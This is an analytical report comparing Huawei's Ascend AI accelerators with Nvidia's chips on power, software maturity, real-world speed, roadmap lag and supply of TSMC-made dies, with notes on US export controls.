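Electricity limits how many chips a data center can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*, by the data-center contractor Introl, lists 1,000 watts for a B200 and 1,400 for a B300. Huawei rates its Atlas 350 card, which uses the slowest grade of its 950PR chip, at just under 600 watts. At these power limits, the Atlas 350 would perform about 1.3 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for an H100 and 3.2 trillion for a B300.

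Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, put the full power requirement of a B200 at 2.17 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the building. The chip itself accounts for less than half of that, so a fair comparison has to cover whole systems. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that Huawei's 910C machine performed 2.6 times fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's B200 rack, so the Ascend's disadvantage in arithmetic is again more than twofold.

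Cunningham estimates, however, that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, the B300 in Nvidia's rack systems. Most of the time in decode, the stage that generates tokens, is spent reading memory, so the 950DT loses little speed by having fewer arithmetic units. It also draws much less power. The older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT. These figures all come from Cunningham's model of the systems, since nobody has published energy measurements of the 950DT and GB300 in the same test.

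### CANN and CUDA

A chip approaches its peak speed only if software keeps its arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, includes a way of programming the chip, a compiler and libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Huawei first released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, more than ten years after Nvidia introduced CUDA, and began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025. Most developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, and they notice CUDA or CANN when a kernel is missing, slow or wrong.

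Programmers cannot simply translate their CUDA kernels for an Ascend. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, describes the difficulty on the first Ascend 910. Nvidia's chips have hardware caches, small fast memories that automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units. On the 910, the programmer has to program every movement of data between the levels of on-chip memory. If those movements are badly planned, the hardware does not compensate, and the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

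The 910 also had little memory bandwidth for its speed. To keep its computing units busy, a program had to perform 213 operations on every byte it read from memory, compared with 153 on an A100, so it had to reuse each piece of data about 1.4 times as much. After tuning their multiplication routine for the chip, Xue and colleagues reached 77% of the highest speed their method allowed. An Ascend can therefore run close to its peak, but only after specialists have tuned its routines, and a model needs many different ones.

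The hardware has since become easier to keep supplied with data. To reach peak FP8 speed, a 950DT has to do about 260 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, and an H100 about 590. When memory bandwidth limits the work, the Ascend leaves a smaller share of its arithmetic units idle, partly because it has fewer of them. But programmers have to schedule work across the 950's two kinds of core, one for multiplying matrices and the other for smaller steps such as rounding and scaling, so that neither waits for the other.

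Better software can raise a chip's output far more than a new chip generation does. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Shan and colleagues measured how fast it ran on different chips as engineers improved the code. On the MI355X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, output rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. On Nvidia's B200, it rose about 1.7 times in six weeks. Epoch AI reports that on one Nvidia system, the choice between two popular programs for serving models changed output almost fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip.

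These swings make any single speed test of an Ascend hard to interpret, because a poor result may reflect a few unfinished kernels. They also explain how Nvidia keeps its lead, since the leading AI companies are the first to run into bottlenecks on its chips, and Nvidia then fixes them for everybody. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei in the same way, because export controls push them towards Ascend and they often publish their code. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA.

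### Where the 60% estimate comes from

The most widely repeated figure for real speed is that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. People usually attribute it to tests by DeepSeek, but there is little evidence that it came from them.

An early version of the 60% figure appears in Connatser's (2025) *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, which quotes a post on X by Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the American cloud company Hyperbolic. Jin gave the figure for inference, based it on "developers [sic] experience" and added that hand-written kernels would raise it. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* credited DeepSeek's research instead, citing an article from the WeChat account AGIHunt. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributed the figure to "testing by DeepSeek" and called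 Jin "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin".

DeepSeek may have published something about this, because xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* mentions DeepSeek reports that have since disappeared. But neither Connatser nor Tom's Hardware describes a test, and nobody can repeat one without knowing the model, the number format, the prompt length and the number of users.

The number also varies between retellings. McGuire writes in one place that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, and in another that it performs 60% as well as an H200. Elsewhere McGuire writes that the H100 performs 60% better than the 910C, which is a different claim, because if the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's speed, the H100 is 67% faster.

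As a rough estimate, 60% of the H100's speed is believable for the 910C. If both chips ran equally efficiently, the 910C should reach 79% of the H100's speed in work limited by FP16 arithmetic and 96% in work limited by bandwidth. A result of 60% would therefore mean that the 910C ran about 63% to 76% as efficiently as the H100. If the H100 ran in FP8 and the 910C in FP16, the 910C's expected speed in work limited by arithmetic would fall to 39% of the H100's, so 60% would be a good result.

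Huawei has published much better numbers. In a paper written with the Chinese startup SiliconFlow, it reported that its 384-chip machine ran DeepSeek's R1 model faster than H100 systems did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. This is a manufacturer's result for a large joined system with carefully tuned software, so it can be true even if an ordinary customer with a few 910Cs gets 60%.

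### Training on Ascend

Both the 60% figure and Huawei's result are for inference. Training demands more of the software because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step for weeks, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Training also needs kernels that calculate how each parameter should change, which inference never uses.

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. Epoch AI reports that the company tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips with help from engineers sent by Huawei, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This account is second-hand and gives no technical cause, so the chips, the network or CANN could have been responsible. The presence of Huawei's engineers suggests that inexperience with CANN was not the whole problem.

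Other developers have succeeded in training models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* dates the first model reportedly trained entirely on such chips to January 2024. Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascends and reported that the calculations used 30% of the chips' peak speed, as Cunningham notes. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei servers. GLM-Image is far smaller than the leading language models, so training it was a much easier test than training R2.

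LongCat 2.0, a language model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, is a more demanding case. Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Cunningham multiplies 6 by 48 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens to get about 10²⁵ operations.

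Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said that each had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks the 64 GB 910B or something similar is most likely. At 0.35 PFLOPS each, 50,000 such chips would take about a week to train the model at full speed, or 22 days at the 30% of full speed that Huawei achieved with Pangu. Cunningham also allows for failures and restarts and estimates 33 days, so the claim is physically plausible. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but it hasn't published how long the run took or how much of the chips' speed it used.

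LongCat is strong evidence that a large model can be trained on Chinese chips, but weaker evidence that they do it efficiently. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much useful training as a 910C or a 950DT, although its peak speed is only about five times the 950DT's in the same format. If so, training on the Ascend 950DT uses roughly half as large a share of the chip's peak speed as training on the GB300. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

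### DeepSeek V4 on the 950DT

DeepSeek V4 is the best evidence that CANN has improved. Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that V4 worked well on only two software layers, CUDA and CANN, on the day of its release. It was almost unusable on AMD's chips at first. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 about a year earlier, only CUDA worked from the first day. DeepSeek has served part of V4's paid traffic from Huawei chips since launch.

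Shan and colleagues also examined a recording of each operation as a 950DT generated tokens with V4. The recording shows the kind of optimization that experts expect on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's engineers had the matrix cores, the vector cores and the network working at the same time, and merged some calculations with the transfers that follow them. They also moved some of the planning from the server's main processor to small processors on the Ascend, which avoids a slow round trip.

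However, V4 was a favorable test for Huawei, because DeepSeek designed the model partly with Ascend in mind and Huawei had time to prepare. A customer with an unusual model would have to write the missing kernels or wait for someone else to write them.

The recording contains no comparison with Nvidia. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis said it had speed measurements from Huawei's chips and planned to test the chips against the H200 and B200 with the same software. Such a test would be far better evidence than the 60% figure. Without it, ratios for the 950DT depend on models such as Cunningham's, which estimates that a GB300 has about three times the inference output of a 950DT. When Cunningham instead starts from a measured result for Nvidia's rack, the estimate is three to five Ascends per Nvidia chip. That measurement used shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia, both of which favored the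 GB300.

A leaked remark supports the same range. According to a transcript that circulated in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Liang runs models on both companies' chips and had little reason to flatter Huawei in a private meeting. But Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable only for inference.

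Developers have also used Ascend for post-training, which refines a model after its main training. A group led by Huawei claims to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models on Ascend*. This is a smaller step than the headline "trained on Huawei" would suggest, because much of post-training is generating and scoring answers, which makes it more like inference than the main training run is.

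### Which older Nvidia chips the Ascends equal

When The New York Times compared Huawei's chips with older Nvidia models in February 2026, most of the Ascends in use were 910Bs and 910Cs. The 910B is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's A100, matching or slightly beating it in FP16 performance but with about a fifth less bandwidth and memory.

The 910C beats the A100 on every listed specification and matches the H100 in bandwidth, but it has only four fifths of the H100's FP16 speed and no FP8 support. If the estimate that it generates text at 60% of the H100's speed is right, it does worse in practice. An A100 has 61% of the H100's bandwidth, so the 910C would be about level with an efficiently used A100.

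The 950DT has as much memory as an H200. Its memory bandwidth matches the H20's, which is between those of the H100 and the H200. Its FP8 speed is half that of an H100. If a model runs well in four bits, the 950DT and the H100 have about the same peak speed, because the H100 has no FP4 circuits and has to do the work in FP8 or a longer format.

The 950PR is the hardest to match to an Nvidia chip. Its FP8 speed is also about half an H100's, but its bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is lower than the 2020 A100's. Epoch AI's closest match is a newer chip, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a cheaper card in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It uses graphics memory instead of HBM and has the same FP4 speed of 2 PFLOPS and bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s.

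None of these Ascend chips matches a B200 or B300 in FP16, FP8 or FP4 performance, memory size or memory bandwidth. The 950 has slightly more chip-to-chip bandwidth than both, at 2 TB/s against 1.8 TB/s.

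## What "two years behind" means

Tobin (2026), in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It’s Still Not Enough*, wrote that Huawei would need almost another two years to make chips that perform as well as Nvidia's current ones. Other analysts put Huawei three or four years behind, or say that Nvidia's best chip will soon be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. All of these figures can be right at once, because they measure different things:

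- Catch-up time: how long it will take Huawei to ship a chip that matches a particular Nvidia chip, such as the H200.
- Lag: how long ago Nvidia first shipped a chip as good as Huawei's best one.
- Ratio: the performance of Nvidia's best chip divided by that of Huawei's best chip on the same date.

Huawei's catch-up time can shrink while the performance ratio grows, because the first is measured against the H200 and the second against Nvidia's best chip at the time. This happened in 2026. In February, Huawei's roadmap put the first Ascend chip to match the H200 20 to 22 months away. By early December, Huawei had brought that chip forward, and it was less than four months away. Over the same period, Nvidia started shipping Rubin, and the ratio of its best chip's total processing performance (TPP) to that of Huawei's best chip rose from 4.3 to 11.

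The lag and the ratio can also change independently. If Nvidia multiplies its performance by g every year and Huawei is L years behind, the ratio is g^L. Nvidia's TPP rose 8.8-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, or about 1.7-fold a year, so a four-year lag at that pace means a ratio of about 9. If Nvidia doubled its performance every year instead, the same four-year lag would mean a ratio of 16.

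### A possible source for the two years

The Times attributed the forecast to Huawei without naming a speaker, a date or an Nvidia chip. The obvious candidate for the source is Eric Xu's roadmap speech of September 2025, but Xu gave dates only for Huawei's own chips, not for matching Nvidia's. He compared the two companies on whole machines and put Huawei ahead. It is therefore unclear who at Huawei made the forecast, or whether anyone made it in those words.

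But anyone could have worked out nearly the same figure from the roadmap. Xu promised the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, 20 to 22 months after the Times article, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8. That would give it a TPP of 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, which is 1% higher than the H200's 989 × 16 = 15,824. It would also have twice the H200's memory and memory bandwidth.

McGuire published this comparison in December 2025, concluding that Huawei would not be able to make a chip more powerful than the H200 for two years. Two months later, "almost another two years" would have been an accurate update. This match makes the H200 the most likely chip behind the Times's claim, though it doesn't prove that the Times got its figure from the roadmap.

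If so, the 960 would only have matched the calculating speed of the H100, a chip from 2022, because the H200 calculates no faster than the H100. McGuire also expected the 960 to become widely available only in 2028, so a company that needed thousands of them would have had to wait more than two years.

### Which Nvidia chips were current

Nvidia's newest chips in February 2026 were the Blackwell models, the B200 and B300. The H200 was current in the narrower sense that it was the best Nvidia chip a Chinese company could hope to buy legally, because the US government had just agreed to consider applications to sell it to China. The Times referred only to Nvidia's current offerings, which most readers would take to mean its best chips.

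Compared with Blackwell, Huawei's planned chips were about two years behind in memory but further behind in arithmetic speed. With 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth and 288 GB of memory, the 960 would have beaten both Blackwell chips on memory in late 2027, but it would have been less than half as fast as the B200 in FP8 and FP4. Epoch AI identified the 970, then due in the fourth quarter of 2028, as the first Ascend that would come close to the B200's peak performance. It was to reach 89% of the B200's speed in both formats, 32 to 34 months after the Times article. No chip on the 2025 roadmap would have matched the B300 in FP4.

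Journalists have kept using "current" loosely. In September 2026, *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) described the upcoming 960DT as a rival to current Nvidia models. The 960DT's planned FP4 speed is 30% of the B300's and 11% of Rubin's.

### The same calculation with the 2026 roadmap

Huawei's revised roadmap moved the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and raised several FP4 targets. The table shows how this changes the catch-up times, counted from the Times article in mid-February 2026. Where an Ascend chip nearly matches the Nvidia chip, the table gives the percentage it reaches.

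| Nvidia chip and measure | First Ascend on the 2025 roadmap | Catch-up time | First Ascend on the 2026 roadmap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, FP8 speed | 960 | 20–22 months | 960DT | 11–13 months |
| B200, memory bandwidth | 960 | 20–22 months | 960DT | 11–13 months |
| B200, FP4 speed | 970 (89%) | 32–34 months | 960PR (89%) | 17–19 months |
| B200, FP8 speed | 970 (89%) | 32–34 months | 970 (80%) | 23–34 months |
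| B300, FP4 speed | None | – | 970 | 23–34 months |

If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, it will have taken about one year to match the H200. "Almost two years" is now a fair estimate for the B200 in FP4, though it wasn't when the Times printed it. Huawei still won't match the B200 in FP8 until 2028, and the 970 will now fall further short of it than Huawei first planned.

The 960PR's result is the least certain in the table because it depends on the reported target of 8 PFLOPS in FP4. Lockwood, who keeps a public reference page on Ascend chips, lists the planned Atlas 960E machine at 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 and 16,000 in FP4 for up to 4,096 chips. That is about 2 and 4 PFLOPS per chip, which matches the targets for the 960DT. If the 8 PFLOPS figure is correct, a machine with as many 960PRs should reach about 32,000 PFLOPS in FP4, but Lockwood's page lists no such total.

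Buyers of complete machines will gain less than the table suggests, because the first large 960 system is due 17 to 19 months after the article was published.

### How the ratio could change

At the end of 2025, McGuire forecast that the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips would rise from about 5 to 17 by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI, using FP4 speed, expected it to rise from 6.75 to about 17.5 in 2027. Its first figure compares the B300 with the 950, and the second is Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2.

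McGuire's figure of 17 could have come from comparing Rubin with the 950, as Epoch AI did, or from comparing a chip about twice as powerful as Rubin with the 960. Such a chip would fit the early plans for Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's follow-up to Rubin. The second comparison is more likely, because McGuire ranks chips by TPP and the 950 was never Huawei's best chip by that measure.

Both comparisons are now out of date. The 960DT should replace the 950 as Huawei's main chip for training and decode early in 2027, and Epoch AI notes reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed until 2028. The next table shows the ratio recalculated from the current plans, using whichever Ascend chip is best on each measure. The figures for the end of 2028 use Epoch AI's estimates for Rubin Ultra, which range from one to two times Rubin's FP4 speed and from 22 to 41 TB/s of bandwidth.

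| Date | Nvidia's best chip | Huawei's best chip | TPP ratio | Bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | B300 | 910C | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| December 2026 | Rubin | 910C (TPP), 950DT (bandwidth) | 11 | 5.5 |
| First quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960DT | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960PR (TPP), 960DT (bandwidth) | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| End of 2028 | Rubin Ultra | 970 | 2.5–5 | 1.5–2.8 |

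Under these plans, the ratio is near its peak in December 2026 and will fall during 2027, the year McGuire and Epoch AI expected it to be highest. Part of the fall is due to timing, because Huawei plans two launches in 2027 while Nvidia's next big step comes in 2028. The ratio jumps when Nvidia launches a new generation and falls between launches.

The other part comes from the shift to four-bit arithmetic (FP4), which gives the 960PR and 970 their high TPP scores. In FP8, Rubin will still be 8.8 times as fast as either version of the 960 and 4.9 times as fast as the 970. A developer who trains in eight bits would see much less improvement than the TPP column shows.

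The last row probably understates Huawei's lag, because Nvidia also plans to launch Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack Feynman's logic dies, which Epoch AI estimates would give it nearly four times as many transistors as the 970 in the same area. Feynman's speed is still unknown, so nobody can calculate a reliable ratio for 2029.

Epoch AI forecast that in 2028 Nvidia's Rubin Ultra would have 9 to 18 times the FP4 performance of Huawei's 960, assuming 4 PFLOPS for the 960. If the 960PR reaches 8 PFLOPS, the range falls to 4.4 to 8.8 times. This is the largest change the September roadmap makes to any published estimate, and it depends almost entirely on one unproven chip.

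Even a steadily falling ratio can take a long time to reach 1. Suppose Huawei doubles its performance every year, as Xu promised, and Nvidia continues at the 1.7-fold pace of the past four years. Huawei would then need about ten years to draw level from a ratio of 4.4 in 2027, or about 15 from the FP8 ratio of 8.8. Neither company is likely to keep up a constant pace that long, but the calculation shows that Huawei could take two years to match one Nvidia chip and still be many years from parity.

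### How long the lag could last

Based on two comparisons, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's 950, from 2026, has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned for the 970 to approach the B200 four years after Nvidia launched it.

Four years understates the 950's lag, because the chip has only half the H100's speed. Nvidia released no data-center flagship between the A100 and the H100. If its chips had improved steadily between the two, they would have reached the 950DT's TPP around the middle of 2021, which would make the lag more than five years.

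Epoch AI's full report used the older roadmap. Somala and Bye published a summary of it on 24 September 2026, a week after Huawei's announcement, and took the new plans into account. They describe a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the full report. Both figures refer to FP4 performance, which Huawei had planned to raise from 2 PFLOPS to 8 and now plans to raise to 14. They still concluded that Huawei would probably remain around four years behind until 2030.

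Whether that is right depends on the measure. In the next table, an Ascend chip counts as matching an Nvidia chip if it reaches at least 80% of that chip's performance. The lag runs from the year Nvidia first offered that performance. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so the table uses its FP8 speed for four-bit work.

| Ascend chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, Q4 2026 | Below H100: over 4 years | H100: about 4 years | H200: 2–3 years |
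| 960DT, Q1 2027 | H100: 4–5 years | H100: 4–5 years | B200: about 2 years |
| 960PR, Q3 2027 | H100: about 5 years | B200: almost 3 years | A100: about 7 years |
| 970, 2028 | B200: 3–4 years | B300: about 3 years | B200: 3–4 years |
| 980, 2029 | B200: 4–5 years | Rubin: about 3 years | Rubin: 3 years or less |

The lag in FP8 is still about four years. Under the new roadmap, the lag in FP4 shrinks to about three years starting in the second half of 2027. That estimate counts the 960PR as a match for the B200, at 89% of its FP4 speed, and the 980 as a match for Rubin, at 80%. If a match required 90%, the lag would be about five years for the 960PR and four for the 980.

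The lag in bandwidth varies most, because Huawei gives its decode and prefill chips such different memory. The 960DT will be only about two years behind in bandwidth, closer than any earlier Ascend in the table. A lag of three or four years also means a smaller ratio in bandwidth than in arithmetic because, as Epoch AI points out, memory has historically improved more slowly.

All of these lags assume that Huawei meets its targets and release dates. They would be longer if the 970 were late or slower than planned, or if they included the software gap, which the specifications don't capture. But Huawei met its 2026 dates for the 950PR and 950DT, so its dates deserve more trust than they did in February 2026.

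### What Huawei's leaders have said

Huawei's leaders admit that their chips are behind. Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that its single chips were still a generation behind American ones. Xu was less optimistic in an interview three months later (Sun, 2025, *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair*). He said HiSilicon had once been a generation ahead of others but was now "one or two generations behind", and that nobody knew how far behind it would be in future.

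Nvidia has launched a new generation about every two years, so one or two generations would mean a lag of two to four years. The 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, fits this description. Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest generation, and the 910C falls between the H100, one generation older, and the A100, two generations older. But Xu was also talking about the limits of chip manufacturing, so he may have meant generations of manufacturing technology.

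Xu has been most pessimistic about manufacturing. In his 2025 speech he repeated his point from the year before that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", but he gave no number of years. Huawei's chip roadmap can still move fast because the company plans to get most of its gains from larger packages and shorter number formats.

In the same interview, however, Xu said a single Huawei chip had "slightly lower" computing power than Nvidia's. This was wrong by any usual measure. The B200 was already 2.9 times as fast as the 910C in FP16, and 5.8 times as fast if the B200 used FP8 and the 910C had to use FP16.

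Xu had a commercial reason both to admit the gap and to play it down. Huawei sells large machines that join hundreds or thousands of chips, and he argued that customers should judge those machines rather than the individual chips. He told the interviewers that if a competitor used five chips, Huawei could use ten. That argument works only if customers believe the gap between individual chips is small enough for Huawei to make up by using more of them.

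His admission that Huawei is behind is still more credible than his claim that it is "slightly" behind, because the admission goes against the company's interest and the specifications support it.

### Nvidia's view and the dispute over export controls

According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a much smaller gap, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. The remark includes no chip, date or measure that anyone could check. If he meant chips already on sale, it conflicts with Nvidia's own specifications, which put the B300 far ahead of every Ascend. He could more reasonably have meant that Chinese engineers can catch up quickly, but that would be a judgement about the future.

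Nvidia has a large financial interest in this question. McGuire writes that the company earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the export controls. If Huawei is about to catch up, the controls cost Nvidia sales without holding China back for long, which is a good argument for lifting them. If Huawei is far behind, the controls deny Chinese companies chips they can't get elsewhere.

According to McGuire, the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales partly because it believed Huawei was becoming a real competitor. In his article, he tries to refute that belief and argues that the export controls are working and should stay.

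McGuire isn't neutral either. ChinaTalk's introduction says he spent a decade as a State Department civil servant and worked on technology and national security in the White House under President Biden, whose administration expanded the controls. He also compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's best chip, which makes the gap look wide, though the immediate policy question was about the older H200.

His method is much easier to check than Huang's remark, because it starts from both companies' published specifications. His two-year catch-up time was correct for the roadmap he had, but it became outdated when Huawei changed its plans. The 960DT is now due 13 to 16 months after his article.

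Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, and its forecast of a four-year lag has held up best since the new roadmap. But the forecast depends on the same company targets, which Huawei and Nvidia publish partly to persuade customers to wait for their next product.

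## The logic dies: made by TSMC, then by SMIC

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Huawei's AI chips contained key parts from TSMC. TechInsights, an Ottawa research firm that takes electronic products apart and sells its findings, had already opened two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips and found TSMC logic dies in both.

### The teardowns of the 910B and 910C

In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. The teardown report wasn't public, so Bloomberg relied on people who knew about it. The Japan Times (2024) reported that TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, TSMC made the die on its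 7 nm process.

Many observers had assumed that SMIC made the 910B. An earlier Tom's Hardware article attributed its die to N+1, SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, and noted that the die was considerably larger than the original 910's. The larger die could mean that SMIC's transistors were less dense, but a designer can also make a die larger by adding circuits, so its size is poor evidence of who made it.

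TechInsights (2025) said in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in "multiple samples" of the 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

TechInsights has not published the measurements that pointed to TSMC. Its *Featured Report Analysis* publicly summarizes a study of the original 910, in which TechInsights attributed the chip to TSMC's N7+ process. The summary lists the kind of features TechInsights examines: the process node, the wiring layers above the transistors, and the bit cells, which are tiny repeated circuits that each store one bit. A foundry uses the same wiring layers and much the same bit cells for many customers, so an analyst can compare an unknown die with dies whose maker is known.

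TSMC's statements are stronger evidence than any single measurement. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* quotes TSMC's reply to the 2025 teardown. TSMC said that the 910C appeared to contain the die TechInsights had analyzed the year before, rather than a newer or more advanced one, and that production and sales of that die had since stopped. TSMC had an interest in saying that the supply had ended, but it had no reason to accept that the die was its own unless this was true.

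A year earlier, TSMC had said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Both statements can be correct if TSMC sold the dies to another customer. The 2025 reply also fits the 910C's design, which puts two dies, each about as fast as the 910B, in one package.

The teardowns don't show how many 910Cs have TSMC dies. Bloomberg wrote of "at least some" of Huawei's leading chips and did not say how many samples TechInsights opened. If only half of all 910Cs had TSMC dies, three chips picked at random would all have them one time in eight. The samples do disprove the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that SMIC made the 910C on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process, and that TSMC had no part in it. Some 910Cs may still contain SMIC dies.

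### How the dies reached Huawei

The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. After sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to two unnamed people interviewed by Reuters and cited by TechSpot. Cao (2025) reports in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

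Huawei could obtain TSMC dies through Sophgo because it is normal for a chip designer to order a large processor. To detect the arrangement, TSMC would have had to find out where the design came from and where the finished dies were going. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo in 2024.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the 910B teardown. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of AI-capable chips at 7 nm or below, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The order also affected other Chinese designers, whether or not they were connected to Huawei.

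### Did the US fine TSMC $1 billion?

There is no good evidence that TSMC was fined $1 billion for the dies, although Notebookcheck wrote in October 2025 that it "got fined" that amount. The figure goes back to an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Cao noted at the time that it was unclear how or when the case would end.

US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to TechSpot, so Epoch AI's figure of $500 million would put the maximum at about $1 billion. That would explain the size of the possible fine, though Reuters may have used a different sum.

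The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not fined TSMC $1 billion by early 2026. On 12 February 2026 it announced that the American toolmaker Applied Materials would pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. The disk-drive maker Seagate had already agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling drives to Huawei, so if TSMC had been fined $1 billion, Applied Materials' penalty would have ranked third or lower. Neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a settlement since then.

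### How many 910Cs the dies could make

Two counts of the dies are widely repeated. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) summarizes the report. Notebookcheck gives the other count, nearly 3 million.

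Each 910C needs two dies, and some packages fail during assembly. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs made it through advanced packaging.

| Count | Dies | Packages Huawei could assemble | Working 910Cs at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| Notebookcheck | Nearly 3 million | Nearly 1.5 million | About 1.1 million |

Notebookcheck wrote that Huawei had obtained dies "for nearly three million Ascend chips", which is ambiguous. If those chips were two-die 910Cs, Huawei would have needed almost 6 million dies, which is hard to reconcile with the $500 million involved. If TSMC charged about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, that money would buy 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so Huawei would have received about 4 million dies, including defective ones. Half of them would have to work to give 2 million usable dies,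 and almost three quarters to give 3 million. Both shares are believable for TSMC's 7 nm process.

The supply could have lasted into 2026 if the higher count of 2.9 million dies is right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, and that 80% of packages worked. Those chips would have used about 1.9 million dies. That would have nearly emptied a stock of 2 million by the end of 2025, but left about a million dies in a stock of 2.9 million, enough for 400,000 more 910Cs. Based on memory supplies, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a similar number, 430,000, in 2026. Any dies from SMIC would have made the stock last longer.

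### The new US rules on Chinese chip designers

Since the Sophgo case, the US government has twice made it harder for a Chinese company to order advanced chips from TSMC on someone else's behalf.

The earlier rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), took effect on 16 January 2025. Since then, when a foundry or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, BIS has presumed they are restricted data-center chips unless the exporter can show otherwise. Exporters had three ways to overcome this presumption, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). BIS (2026) describes them as relying on chip designers on an approved list, on approved packaging companies, or on "authorized" designers that meet certain criteria. In April 2026 BIS extended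 a deadline for authorized designers to 31 December 2026.

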